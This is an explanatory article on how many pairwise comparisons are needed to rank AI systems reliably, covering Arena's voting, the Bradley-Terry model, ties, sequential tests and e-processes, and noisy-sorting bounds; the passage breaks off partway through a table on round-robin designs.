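# How many comparisons are needed to rank AI systems reliably

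## What does a pairwise leaderboard measure, and when is its order reliable?

A pairwise leaderboard ranks AI systems using comparisons in which a judge reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The judge may be another AI model or a person, and a comparison made by a person is called a vote. A statistical model uses these choices to give each system a score, which determines its rank. The method suits conversation, drafting and other open-ended work for which nobody can write an answer key. But the results are noisy because judges disagree, prompts differ, and the weaker of two systems often gives the better answer. A small number of comparisons can therefore easily rank two systems in the wrong order.

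The best-known pairwise leaderboard is Arena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched as Chatbot Arena in spring 2023. It later became a company, LMArena, which took the name Arena in 2026, according to AI Engineer's *AI model evaluation and leaderboards*. Arena collected about 4,700 valid votes in its first week. By 22 November 2026, its text leaderboard had 9,241,799 votes and 427 models (Arena, 2026). The company also ranks systems that make images, write software or search the web. In June 2026 the whole platform had more than 82 million votes and 10 million monthly visitors, according to its chief executive, Angelopoulos, in *$100M in eight months*.

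### From a prompt to a vote

In Arena's battle mode, a visitor types any prompt, and the site picks two models and shows their answers side by side without names. After the visitor votes for one answer, the site reveals the names and samples new models for the next response, as Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* describes. Only votes cast before the names appear affect the ranking. People can also choose two models by name in a separate mode, but Arena's *FAQ* states that those votes don't count toward the public leaderboard.

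*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes an interface with extra buttons, "tie" and "both are bad", for voters who cannot decide. LMSYS, the research group that ran the site in its early years, counted a tie as half a win and half a loss.

Arena discards some of the votes it collects. According to the July 2025 entries in its *Leaderboard Changelog*, removing surplus copies of very common prompts cut about 10% of votes, and a filter for prompts that try to make a model reveal its identity caught under 4%. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a new model needs at least 1,000 votes, and typically more, before it is listed on the leaderboard.

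### Win probabilities and rating points

Each vote is a noisy measurement of a win probability, which is the chance that a judge prefers one system to another on a prompt drawn from a stated mix. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two equally weighted prompts. Judges prefer system A with probability 0.9 on the first prompt and 0.6 on the second, so A's win probability is 0.75. The gap, meaning the distance from one half, is 25 percentage points.

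A's win probability depends on the mix of prompts. If the second prompt came up three times as often as the first, that probability would fall to 0.675, even though neither system had changed. The mix can also reverse the order. Suppose judges preferred A with probability only 0.3 on the second prompt. A would win 60% of comparisons if the two prompts were equally common, but if the second were three times as common, A would win 45% and rank below the other system. Arena's order therefore applies to the prompts its visitors type and the tastes of those who vote.

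A complete comparison of AI systems would give a win probability for every pair. The 427 models on the text leaderboard form 90,951 pairs. Nine million votes spread evenly would give each pair about a hundred, but the actual votes are spread very unevenly because Arena retires old models, many of which were never compared with the newest ones. With this many models, estimating each pair's win probability separately is not feasible.

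The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, replaces the table with one score per system. If d is A's score minus B's score, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Only differences matter, so adding the same number to every score changes nothing. Leaderboards usually convert the scores to the Elo scale familiar from chess, by multiplying them by 400/ln 10 (about 173.7) and adding a constant. With D as A's lead in these rating points, the formula becomes

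P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

For a lead of 100 points, the exponent is −0.25, and 10 to that power is 0.562. The leader therefore wins 1/(1 + 0.562), or 64%, of comparisons and loses more than a third.

| Lead in rating points | Win probability of the leader | Expected wins in 1,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% | 514 |
| 50 | 57.1% | 571 |
| 100 | 64.0% | 640 |
| 200 | 76.0% | 760 |
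| 400 | 90.9% | 909 |

Between closely matched systems, a gap of one percentage point corresponds to about seven rating points.

Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Votes on one pair then help estimate the win probabilities for other pairs. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, the formula gives A a 76% chance of beating C, even if A and C have never met. This assumes that a single scale can represent preferences. When it can't, "best" needs another definition, such as the Condorcet winner (a system that beats every other one head to head) or the system with the highest Borda score (its average win probability against a random opponent).

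Arena's first leaderboard used the updating rule from chess, which shifts two players' ratings after each game and so gives recent games more weight. That makes sense for people, whose play improves and declines. A released language model usually stays the same, and LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) gave this as a reason for switching to the Bradley-Terry model, in which the order of the votes makes no difference. The switch made the ratings noticeably more stable. However, LMSYS noted that companies can change a hosted model without notice.

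### Why judges compare instead of scoring

Asking each judge for a mark out of ten seems simpler than asking for a choice between two answers. A mark also carries more information, since two marks can be turned into a comparison but not the reverse. By this reasoning, marks should never do worse than comparisons.

Human judges tend to make fewer errors when they compare two items directly than when they score each one. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) reports seven experiments on a crowdsourcing site, each with 100 people randomly assigned to score items or compare them in pairs. The researchers converted the scores into comparisons and counted errors, or disagreements where no true answer existed. Direct comparison did better in all seven tasks. The error rate for the areas of circles was 6% with comparison and 18% with scoring, and for distances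 between cities it was 17% and 46%. The difference was slight for the quality of advertising taglines, at 29% and 31%. Comparing was also faster in every task. Scoring is probably less accurate because people don't naturally compare two things by scoring each one first, so producing the scores adds noise.

Marks also need a common scale. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) warns that even trained raters use a scale differently from one another, and that the same rater's use of it can change from day to day. The problem is worse on a site open to anyone. Chiang and colleagues chose comparisons for Arena because it was hard to set a consistent grading standard across so many users.

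AI judges have a related weakness. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), the judge scored answers separately and used so few distinct values that competing answers often tied. The paper then tested GPT-5 on 7,000 pairs, showing it both answers together and asking which was better. It nearly always chose one, and its decisions improved substantially.

The extra sensitivity has a drawback, because a judge who sees two answers together may be swayed by a difference that should not count. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) gives an example from AI judges of recorded speech. Adding a second of silence to each end of a clip barely changed one judge's scores, but in direct comparisons its preference for the padded clip dropped to 0.069. Other judges reacted less consistently.

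Pairwise comparisons also don't measure absolute quality. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021) points out that a poor system can beat a very poor one by a wide margin. A system can therefore earn a high rating by beating the others on the leaderboard, even if its answers aren't good enough to use.

### What "reliable" can mean

No finite set of noisy comparisons makes an order certain. A claim of reliability therefore needs an error rate, the accepted probability that the reported result is wrong, and it needs a statement of which result that is. At an error rate of 5%, the usual goals are these:

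- The better of two systems: the procedure names the weaker one in at most 5% of repeated runs.
- The best of many: in at most 5% of runs does it name any system other than the true leader. The order further down may be wrong.
- The right top ten: in at most 5% of runs does an outsider get in and push a rightful member out. The order inside the ten does not matter.
- The full order: in at most 5% of runs does any pair, anywhere in the ranking, stand the wrong way round.
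- An order wrong only between near-equals: one first picks a tolerance, say a gap of one percentage point. In at most 5% of runs does the ranking reverse a pair whose gap exceeds it. Statisticians call such a ranking "probably approximately correct", or PAC.

A whole ranking can be wrong much more than 5% of the time even if each pair is wrong only 5% of the time. A ranking of ten systems is correct exactly when all nine neighbouring pairs are in the right order. If each of those pairs had an independent 5% chance of error, the whole ranking would be correct only 63% of the time. Reducing the chance of error to about 0.56% per neighbouring pair is enough to keep the ranking's error rate under 5%.

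The tolerance in the last goal matters just as much, because two systems with almost the same win probability can take a great many comparisons to rank, and two exactly equal systems have no correct order. An approximate order seems sensible for most leaderboard readers, who want to choose a model and would lose little by picking the slightly weaker of two close ones, but a developer who wants to advertise first place needs the exact winner.

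A leaderboard can also give a model a range of places when scores are too close to settle the order. Arena publishes each model's score with a confidence interval, a range of values compatible with the votes. It uses these intervals to calculate a "rank spread", the best and worst places a model could hold. Suppose a model's interval runs from 1,200 to 1,210 points and exactly three others have intervals wholly above 1,210. Its best possible place is fourth. If exactly eight others, including those three, have intervals that reach above 1,200, its worst possible place is ninth.

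The guarantee such a range gives depends on how its confidence intervals are built. Chiang and colleagues used a joint confidence set, which covers all the models' scores at once with a chosen probability. They ranked each model by counting only the rivals clearly above it, which let them bound the chance of ranking even one model too low. Separate 95% intervals for each score do not give that protection, because about 21 of 427 such intervals should miss the true score.

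### Sampling error and bias

All these error rates refer to sampling error, which comes from chance differences in which prompts and judges are included. More comparisons reduce it, but slowly. If the true win probability is 64%, the observed share of wins in 1,000 independent comparisons will usually lie between 61% and 67%. With 4,000 comparisons the range is about half as wide, from 62.5% to 65.5%.

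Bias pushes the results in one direction, and more comparisons don't remove it. If judges tend to favour the answer on the left and one system always appears there, a million votes will give a precise estimate of that system's win rate, but the estimate will be too high.

A single change at Arena had both effects. From March 2026 it turned 10% of ordinary chat sessions into comparisons between two randomly sampled models, and on 12 May it began to count those votes. The additional votes tightened the confidence intervals. They also introduced two biases, described in the changelog, one favouring the model on the left and the other favouring models from the same organisation as the model that had written the earlier turns of the chat. Arena added a term for each bias to its Bradley-Terry fit to keep them out of the models' scores. Such a correction works only for a bias that somebody has noticed.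 The new votes also came with longer and harder prompts, more of them about coding. This changed the prompt mix and therefore the win probabilities themselves, which no correction for judges' habits would undo.

Sometimes it is impossible to tell from the votes whether a difference between two models is real. In 2023 LMSYS separated the votes for two versions of GPT-4 that it had previously pooled. The March version scored 1,201 points and the June version 1,152, a gap that implies a 57% chance of the March version winning a direct comparison. Users might have preferred the March version, or the gap might have come from differences in voters and opponents. Arena had retired the March version when the June version arrived, so the two had faced different voters, and the March version had never met the models that joined later. Collecting more votes on the June version alone would not have separated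 these explanations. LMSYS therefore put the March version back online and paired the two directly. After 1,000 new votes, the March version was still performing strongly.

Uneven pairing is easier to correct. Arena gives more weight to the kinds of comparison that occur less often, and claims in its policy that the scores therefore "remain unbiased" however often it samples each model. This claim applies only to bias from the sampling rates, not to bias from voters' habits or the choice of prompts. Arena also found that the reweighting it introduced in July 2025 widened its confidence intervals.

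For a given number of comparisons, sampling error also depends on which pairs receive them. A fixed design sets the number of comparisons for each pair in advance, for instance a hundred each. An adaptive design chooses the next pair based on earlier results. Under the rule that Chiang and colleagues tested, the more one extra vote would narrow a pair's confidence interval, the more often that pair is chosen.

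## How many comparisons does it take to tell two systems apart?

With two systems there is only one pair to compare, so the number of comparisons needed depends on the gap between them, the error rate and the rule for stopping. The simplest rule is to fix the number in advance and look at the result once.

### A number fixed in advance

Suppose a judge makes n independent comparisons between systems A and B and always picks a winner. If the systems are equally good, A's share of the wins will be near one half, with a standard deviation of 0.5/√n. Under an ordinary two-sided test with a 5% error rate, the difference is significant when A's share is more than 1.96 standard deviations from one half, because a gap that large would occur in only 5% of runs between equally good systems.

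A test can also miss a real difference. Its power is the chance of detecting a gap of a given size, and the usual target is 80%. Let g be the gap, so that A's true win probability is 1/2 + g. A's observed share then scatters around 1/2 + g, with almost the same standard deviation as before. It lands beyond the cutoff 80% of the time if 1/2 + g lies 0.84 standard deviations past that cutoff. The gap must therefore equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard deviations:

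g = 2.80 × 0.5/√n

Solving for n gives

n = 1.96/g²

The 1.96 in this last formula is 2.80² divided by 4, and it matches the cutoff only by coincidence.

| Lead in rating points | Gap in percentage points | Direct comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.0 | 100 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 380 |
| 20 | 2.9 | 2,400 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 9,500 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 38,000 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 950,000 |

The two versions of GPT-4 that LMSYS paired directly in 2023 were 49 points apart, a difference that takes about 400 comparisons to confirm. A ten-point lead, which would be respectable at the top of a leaderboard, takes more than twenty times as many. These counts don't correct for flaws in the judging. Careless judges shrink the measured gap, and biased judges can make the weaker system rank higher.

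Halving the gap between two systems quadruples the number of comparisons needed to tell them apart, because halving the random error takes four times as many comparisons. For close systems, the number needed is roughly 950,000 divided by the square of the lead in points.

Making the error rate stricter adds far fewer comparisons than trying to detect a smaller lead. The tail of the bell curve falls off roughly as e^(−z²/2), where z is the cutoff in standard deviations, so z² grows only with the logarithm of 1/(error rate). A ten-point lead takes 9,500 comparisons at a 5% error rate, 14,100 at 1%, and 20,600 at 0.1%. An error rate of one in a million takes about 40,000, only slightly more than a five-point lead takes at 5%.

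Someone who must choose one of the two systems needs fewer comparisons. Suppose this person wants to avoid the weaker system 95% of the time when the lead is ten points or more, and doesn't mind a mistake when the lead is smaller. They can then pick whichever system has more wins, and the gap needs to be only 1.64 standard deviations. This takes 0.68/g² comparisons, or about 3,300 for a ten-point lead.

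### What ties do to the count

Suppose that out of 1,000 votes, A gets 360, B gets 340, and 300 are ties. The table below gives the results for three ways of treating the ties. Its last column is the number of votes needed for 80% power if these proportions stay the same.

| Treatment of ties | A's share of wins | A's lead in points | Votes needed, ties included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard them | 51.4% | 10 | 13,700 |
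| Count each as half a win and half a loss | 51.0% | 7 | 13,700 |
| Award each by tossing a coin | 51.0% | 7 | 19,600 |

Discarding ties widens the gap between the two systems' win rates but leaves fewer votes. Counting each tie as half a win keeps every vote and narrows the gap, but it also reduces the noise, because a half is closer to the average than a win or a loss is. As a result, both methods require collecting the same number of votes. Breaking ties with a coin flip adds noise and no information. A site without a tie button may add the same kind of noise if visitors who see no difference pick a side at random.

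A published lead is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the leaderboard scored ties. If 30% of votes are ties and a leaderboard that counts them as half-wins reports a ten-point lead, the lead among decisive votes is about 14 points. Confirming it takes about 6,600 votes, including ties, which is fewer than the 9,500 in the first table. If the leaderboard instead calculates the ten-point lead from decisive votes alone, confirming it takes about 13,500.

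Some statistical models treat a tie as an outcome of its own. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, apply two of them to Arena data. Write a and b for the exponentials of the two systems' scores. In Davidson's model

P(A wins) = a / (a + b + ν√(ab))

and in the model of Rao and Kupper

P(A wins) = a / (a + νb)

where ν sets how common ties are. Under Davidson's model the ratio of A's wins to B's is still a/b, so its rating points agree with those one gets by discarding ties. Rao and Kupper assume that a judge declares a tie whenever the perceived difference is below some threshold. On their scale, if equal systems tie 30% of the time, a ten-point lead corresponds to about 13 points among decisive votes and needs some 8,000 votes in total.

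Both models make ties more frequent as systems get closer in strength, which is when the number of comparisons needed is already largest. But Ameli and colleagues found that using a single ν for all pairs left errors of more than 10% in the fit to tied votes. Letting the tendency to tie vary by pair cut those errors by two orders of magnitude. An analyst planning to compare two particular systems should therefore estimate the share of ties from a small trial on that pair.

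### Why checking early breaks the test

Votes arrive one at a time, and few people who run a leaderboard will wait for the 9,500th before checking the results. When two systems are equally good, the difference in wins drifts up and down at random, and at a single planned check it is beyond the significance cutoff in 5% of runs. Someone who checks repeatedly and stops at the first significant result also declares a winner in runs where the difference would later have fallen back within the cutoff. The chance of a false winner is 8% with two evenly spaced checks, 14% with five, and 19% with ten. If the checks never end, a false winner is certain to appear eventually.

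Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, measured the effect of repeated looks at the results on a simulated benchmark of 2,000 questions with six equally accurate models. They used two standard tests, each corrected for the number of pairs, at a nominal error rate of 5%. The tests produced at least one false claim about the ranking in 3.3% and 3.6% of runs with a single planned look, and in 30% and 51% with 200 looks. Exact equality is the worst case, and when the closest models differed by 0.4 percentage points in accuracy, 200 looks gave false claims in 4.6% and 11.7% of runs.

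The same flaw affects procedures that look more careful. *CELEUS*, by Zhou, Ye and colleagues, points out that some methods for evaluating language models keep recomputing a 95% confidence interval until it is narrow enough. Such an interval may no longer cover the true value 95% of the time. One old remedy is to schedule a few looks at the results in advance and use a stricter cutoff at each, but this works only if the evaluator keeps to the schedule.

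### Wald's sequential test

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald devised a test that lets researchers check the results after every observation. It compares two hypotheses, for example that A leads by ten points and that B leads by ten points. A win for A has probability 0.514 under the first hypothesis and 0.486 under the second, so it is 1.059 times as likely under the first. The likelihood ratio starts at 1, is multiplied by 1.059 each time A wins, and is divided by 1.059 each time B wins. For a 5% error rate in both directions, sampling stops when the ratio reaches 19 (0.95 divided by 0.05) or falls to 1/19.

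Since a win and a loss cancel, the test reduces to stopping as soon as one system is 52 wins ahead. If the true lead is ten points, this takes about 1,630 comparisons on average, half the 3,300 that a fixed design needs for the same error rate. With a lead of 100 points, the average is below 200. As Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues recount, Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. The proof covers the two hypotheses but not the values between them.

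The weakness is that somebody has to choose the ten-point lead beforehand. If the true lead is only one point, the 52-win rule selects the weaker system in 43% of runs.

### Evidence as a gambler's capital

An e-process removes the need to assume a minimum gap. It measures evidence as the capital of an imaginary gambler who starts with one unit. Before each comparison the gambler stakes a fraction λ of the current capital on A, at even odds. If A wins, the capital grows by a factor of 1 + λ, and if A loses, it shrinks by a factor of 1 − λ. With a constant stake, the capital after W wins and L losses is

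E = (1 + λ)^W × (1 − λ)^L

If the systems are equal, the average factor is exactly 1, so the gambler can't expect to profit. If A is weaker, the gambler loses on average. Large growth in the gambler's capital is therefore evidence that A is better.

An inequality that the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939 determines how large the capital must be. If a gambler starts with 1 unit and the bets are fair or unfavourable, the chance that the capital ever reaches K units is at most 1/K. If the chance of reaching 20 were 1/10, for example, a gambler who always stopped at 20 would leave with at least 2 units on average, which is impossible in a fair game. The bound covers the whole future of the game, so one can check the capital after every comparison.

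A second gambler bets on B in the same way. If the only error that matters is naming the weaker system, only the gambler betting on that system can cause it, so a threshold of 20 keeps the error rate to at most 5%. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues use this threshold. They also give a threshold of 40 for an exact tie, where either gambler could reach a false success by luck. Each gambler then has at most a 2.5% chance of doing so, which keeps the total error rate to at most 5%.

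Here is a short run in which both gamblers stake half their capital each time, so that the factors are 1.5 and 0.5.

| Comparisons so far | Wins, A to B | Capital of the gambler on A | Capital of the gambler on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 0 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2 to 0 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 2 to 1 | 1.13 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 7 to 1 | 8.54 | 0.01 |
| 9 | 7 to 2 | 4.27 | 0.02 |
| 13 | 11 to 2 | 21.6 | 0.001 |
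| 15 | 13 to 2 | 48.7 | 0.0003 |

The capital on A passes 20 at the thirteenth comparison and 40 at the fifteenth. Someone applying the ordinary rule of 1.96 standard deviations after every comparison would have declared a winner when the score was 7 to 1.

### Choosing the stake

The best constant stake is twice the gap between the win probability and 50%. For a win probability of 64%, the stake is 28%, so each win multiplies the e-process by 1.28 and each loss multiplies it by 0.72. The likelihood ratio of 64% against 50% changes by the same factors, so with this stake the e-process is Wald's ratio with only the upper threshold.

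The logarithm of the capital then grows by about 2g² per comparison. To reach a threshold of 40, it has to grow by ln 40, or 3.69, so the expected number of comparisons is about 3.69/(2g²) = 1.84/g². Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues prove a general version, in which the expected number approaches the logarithm of the threshold divided by the growth rate as the error rate gets small. More informative prompts raise the growth rate. Singh and Chowdhury (2026) confirmed the same relation for a different task in *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment*. They had language models answer one prompt repeatedly until an e-process certified that a single answer had a true majority, and the number of answers needed varied inversely with the growth rate.

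Staking half the best value slows the growth of the gambler's capital by a quarter. Staking too much is much worse. At about twice the best value, growth stops, and beyond that the gambler tends towards ruin even though A is better. Khosravi and Huo show this with six simulated models with accuracies from 50% to 60%. A fixed stake of 25% settled 6.5 of the 15 pairs after 5,000 questions and only 7.0 after 20,000, compared with 14.0 for a method that averages the capital of five gamblers staking between 3% and 50%.

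Averaging is legitimate because the average of several fair games is also fair. The average can never fall below a fifth of the best gambler's capital, so at worst the best gambler has to reach 200 instead of 40. That takes 44% more comparisons, because the number needed grows with the logarithm of the target. However, in comparisons without ties, even a 3% stake loses money on average when the lead is below about five rating points, so a leaderboard with closer rivals needs smaller stakes on the list.

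### Sequential and fixed counts compared

The next table gives the average number of comparisons at an error rate of 5%, with a threshold of 40 for the e-processes. Each fixed test has 80% power to detect the lead it was planned for.

| Method | True lead of 100 points | True lead of 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test planned for the true lead | 100 | 9,500 |
| Fixed test planned for a ten-point lead | 9,500 | 9,500 |
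| E-process with the best stake | 95 | 8,900 |
| E-process averaging five stakes | at most 140 | at most 12,900 |

The fixed test is better for someone who knows the gap and will look only once. The e-process needs slightly fewer comparisons on average, but the number varies a great deal from run to run. With a ten-point lead and the best stake, it has stopped by the 9,500th comparison in about two-thirds of runs, while the fixed test detects the difference in 80%. But hardly anyone knows the gap in advance, and a fixed test planned for a close race uses 9,500 comparisons even when the gap is large enough to detect with 140. If an e-process is inconclusive, one can also simply collect more votes. If the systems are exactly equal, it will usually never stop, and whoever pays for the votes must end it and leave the pair unresolved.

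In two studies of benchmark scores, methods that allow looking at the results at any time detected only slightly fewer differences than methods that don't. Khosravi and Huo ran a simulation with 15 true differences to find, some of them tiny. The ordinary method found 11.97 on average with one look after 2,000 questions, while their e-process method found 11.62 and allowed 200 looks. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) examined nine pairs of neighbouring models on a real benchmark. The fixed test left four pairs unresolved, and the e-process left five.

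### From one pair to several

Gu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models*, apply e-processes to human preferences between language models as the votes come in. Their method, SERPANT, tests each pair in both directions and limits the chance of ever making a false claim about any pair. It picks the next pair as a tournament would, concentrating on models that are hard to separate. The guarantee still holds because the method chooses the pair and sets its bet on the outcome before the vote comes in. The method can stop once the evidence is strong enough, which Gu and colleagues expect to save a substantial part of the cost of human judgments. An extension identifies the top k models without ranking all the models below them.

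To cover all pairs at once, SERPANT divides the error rate equally among them, as Khosravi and Huo describe. M models give M(M − 1) possible claims that one model beats another, so the threshold for each claim becomes M(M − 1) divided by the error rate. At a 5% error rate, that is the 40 used above for two models and 1,800 for ten. The threshold for ten models is 45 times as high, but reaching it takes only about twice as many comparisons per pair, again because the number needed grows with the logarithm of the threshold. SERPANT then infers further rankings from the established results, so if A beats B and B beats C, it places A above C. Khosravi and Huo found that a finer correction gains little, certifying about 7% more true differences after 500 questions in their simulations and at most 3% more by 4,000.

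SERPANT assumes that the prompts are independent draws from one source. In *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when this assumption fails, using a version of SERPANT adapted to benchmarks that models answer repeatedly. They simulated five pairs of equally good models on 100 questions. The adapted version stayed within its error rate when the questions were independent and uniform. But it made too many false claims when two models were equal overall but each was better on different questions, or when answers within a block of questions depended on one another.

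Gao and colleagues also split 20 real runs of the same model into two groups of ten and compared them as if they were different models. Their adaptation of SERPANT declared a false winner more often than their own method did. They were promoting a rival method and had not used SERPANT on the stream of fresh prompts it was built for, so we can't judge its intended use from this result. But the result shows that the guarantee depends on how the prompts arrive. If the questions that favour A happen to come first, the capital on A can reach the threshold before the remaining questions bring it back down. Several votes from one visitor's conversation can cause a similar problem, because they carry less information than the same number of votes from different visitors.

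## How many comparisons does it take to order a whole field?

A field of K systems contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for ten systems and 4,950 for a hundred. Testing every pair separately would waste comparisons, because results on some pairs also give information about others. The number of comparisons saved by using that information depends on how noisy the comparisons are and how closely matched the systems are.

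### Sorting with perfect and with noisy comparisons

Suppose first that the better system always wins. K systems can be ranked in K! orders, and a comparison has two possible outcomes, so at best it halves the number of orders still possible. Finding the right order therefore takes at least log₂(K!) comparisons, or roughly K log₂ K for a large field (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011, *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*). Ten systems have 3,628,800 possible orders, so ranking them takes at least 22 comparisons.

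Binary insertion comes close to this minimum. It places each new system in an already sorted list by comparing it with the middle entry, then with the middle of the half where it belongs, and so on. Ten systems take at most 25 comparisons and a hundred take at most 573.

Binary insertion chooses each pair based on earlier results, which a fixed design cannot do. When the better system always wins, two neighbours in the order have identical results against every other system, so only a direct comparison shows which is better. Nobody knows beforehand which systems are neighbours. If a plan for ten systems omits one of the 45 pairs at random, there is a 20% chance that the omitted pair are neighbours, which would leave the order unsettled. Jamieson and Nowak prove that if pairs are chosen at random, almost all pairs must be compared, even when known similarities between the items rule out most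 orders.

Now suppose that each comparison gives the wrong answer with the same probability p, whichever two systems meet. One could repeat each of the K log K steps of a sorting procedure about log K times and take the majority answer, which requires order K log² K comparisons in total. In 1994 Feige, Raghavan, Peleg and Upfal found a method that needs only order K log K. It also inserts systems one at a time, but it can go back when later comparisons cast doubt on an earlier one, so the early steps don't have to be certain.

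Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, worked out the exact number for large fields:

[ 1/I(p) + 1/((1 − 2p) log₂((1 − p)/p)) ] × K log₂ K

Here I(p) = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the information, in bits, that one noisy comparison provides. The first term in the brackets accounts for the comparisons needed to narrow K! orders down to one, and the second for those needed to confirm that each system is on the right side of its neighbour. If 10% of comparisons are wrong, the bracket equals 2.28, so a hundred systems need about 1,500 comparisons. If the better system wins only 51.4% of the time, as with a ten-point lead, the bracket is about 2,100 and the total is 1.4 million. For a small gap g, the total is close to 0.625 K ln K/g², so it grows with the inverse square of the gap, as it does for a single pair.

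These results assume that repeating a comparison gives fresh evidence. In 2008, Braverman and Mossel studied the case where each pair can be compared only once. Gu and Xu note that no method can then recover the exact order with high probability. With a hundred systems and 10% errors, about ten of the 99 neighbouring pairs will be judged in the wrong order, and no other result can correct them. Similarly, if an AI judge always gives the same verdict on the same two answers, asking it again adds no evidence, so a ranker needs new prompts to get more.

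### When neighbours are nearly equal

A constant error probability is a poor description of AI systems. The best of ten usually beats the worst far more reliably than it beats the second best. Ren, Liu and Shroff (2019), in *On Sample Complexity Upper and Lower Bounds for Exact Ranking*, let every pair have its own win probability. Write Δᵢ for the gap between system i and whichever of its neighbours in the order is harder to separate from it, and δ for the error rate. They prove that finding the exact order takes a number of comparisons at least proportional to

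Σᵢ (1/Δᵢ²) × [ ln(K/δ) + ln ln(1/Δᵢ) ]

The double logarithm is there because the gaps aren't known in advance, and it is small. For ten systems and an error rate of 5%, ln(K/δ) is 5.3, while a ten-point lead makes the double logarithm 1.4. Because the proof leaves a constant factor unspecified, the formula shows how the number of comparisons needed varies between fields, but not the actual number for any one field.

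If ten systems are spaced 20 points apart, each gap is 2.9 percentage points, 1/Δᵢ² is about 1,200, and the ten terms add up to 12,000. If the fifth and sixth systems are only five points apart and the other spacings stay the same, their terms rise to about 19,000 each and the sum to 48,000. That one close pair then accounts for four-fifths of the comparisons needed.

Crowding has a similar effect. If twice as many evenly spaced systems share the same range of scores, each gap halves and each term quadruples. There are also twice as many terms, so the sum grows about eightfold. Uneven spacing makes the sum larger still.

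The proof starts with an easier problem, in which the whole order is known except which system is ahead within the first and second, within the third and fourth, and so on. This leaves separate two-system problems. Ren and colleagues construct them so that reversing a pair doesn't change how its members fare against other systems, so only direct comparisons within the pair help. Settling a pair with gap Δ and error probability ε takes on the order of (1/Δ²) ln(1/ε) comparisons. The error probabilities of all the pairs must together stay near δ, so with similar gaps each pair gets about δ/K, which produces the factor ln(K/δ). Repeating the argument with the second and third, the fourth and fifth, and so on covers the remaining neighbours. The original problem reveals none of the order in advance, so it needs at least as many comparisons.

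That construction fails under the Bradley-Terry model, because two systems' results against other systems show which of the two is stronger. Ren and colleagues use a different proof to establish the same bound for this case, though the constant may differ. Knowing that the model holds can therefore reduce the number of comparisons by at most a constant factor on the hardest problems of this kind.

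The bound assumes that comparisons are independent and that there is one true order in which each system wins more than half of its comparisons with every system below it. The factor ln(K/δ) also requires either a very small error rate or gaps that are not too unequal. If a single pair is far closer than all the others, a procedure can allocate most of its permitted error to that pair and avoid the ln K term for it.

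The procedure must also stay within its allowed error rate in every possible field, so it can't rely on an assumption that holds only in some. Suppose A beats B in 51% of comparisons, A beats C in 99%, and B beats C in 98%. If we assume that the most lopsided pair consists of the best and worst systems, we can find the order by telling 99% from 98%, which is much easier than telling 51% from 50%. But this shortcut gives the wrong order in some other fields.

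The bound applies to both fixed and adaptive designs. Under the same conditions, an adaptive procedure by Ren and colleagues reaches it, up to a constant factor, provided that each system beats those ranked far below it at least as often as those ranked just below it.

### How indirect comparisons help a fixed design

A fixed design can't concentrate on the close pairs, because it is chosen before anyone knows which pairs are close. The natural plan is a round robin, in which every pair gets the same number of comparisons, m. Judging each pair only on its own m comparisons would take a great many comparisons, but the Bradley-Terry model can also use indirect comparisons through other systems.

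Scores here are in the model's natural units, where one unit is 173.7 rating points. When two systems, A and B, are nearly even, m direct comparisons give an estimate of the difference between their scores with variance 4/m. Adding A's estimated lead over a third system, C, to C's estimated lead over B gives a second estimate. Its variance is 8/m, because each lead has variance 4/m. Each of the K − 2 systems other than A and B provides a separate estimate in this way.

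The best combination weights each estimate by its precision, the inverse of its variance, and the precisions add up:

m/4 + (K − 2) × m/8 = mK/8

The variance of the fitted difference is therefore 8/(mK), compared with 4/m from direct comparisons alone, so pooling reduces the variance by a factor of K/2. *Uncertainty quantification in the Bradley-Terry-Luce model* (Gao, Shen and Zhang, 2021) gives nearly the same result by a different method. In an even round robin, its large-field approximation gives each fitted score a variance of 4/(m(K − 1)) and the difference between two scores a variance of 8/(m(K − 1)).

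With ten systems and 100 comparisons per pair, a round robin uses 4,500 comparisons. The standard error of one system's lead over another is 35 points when estimated from their 100 direct comparisons alone. Fitting all 4,500 comparisons together reduces it to 15.5 points, the same as 500 direct comparisons would give.

The same arithmetic describes electrical circuits. If each pair is a wire whose resistance is the variance from its direct comparisons, then a chain of comparisons behaves like resistors in series, and separate routes between two systems behave like resistors in parallel. The variance of any score difference is the effective resistance between the two systems. *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama, 2019) showed that the best achievable error scales with the square root of the network's resistance, up to logarithmic factors.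 *Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons in General Graphs and Graphs with Locality* (Chen, 2023) extended the analysis to the error for each pair. The table applies these circuit rules to three ways of spending 4,500 comparisons on ten nearly equal systems.

| Design | Pair | Standard error of the lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Round robin, 100 per pair | Any two systems | 15.5 |
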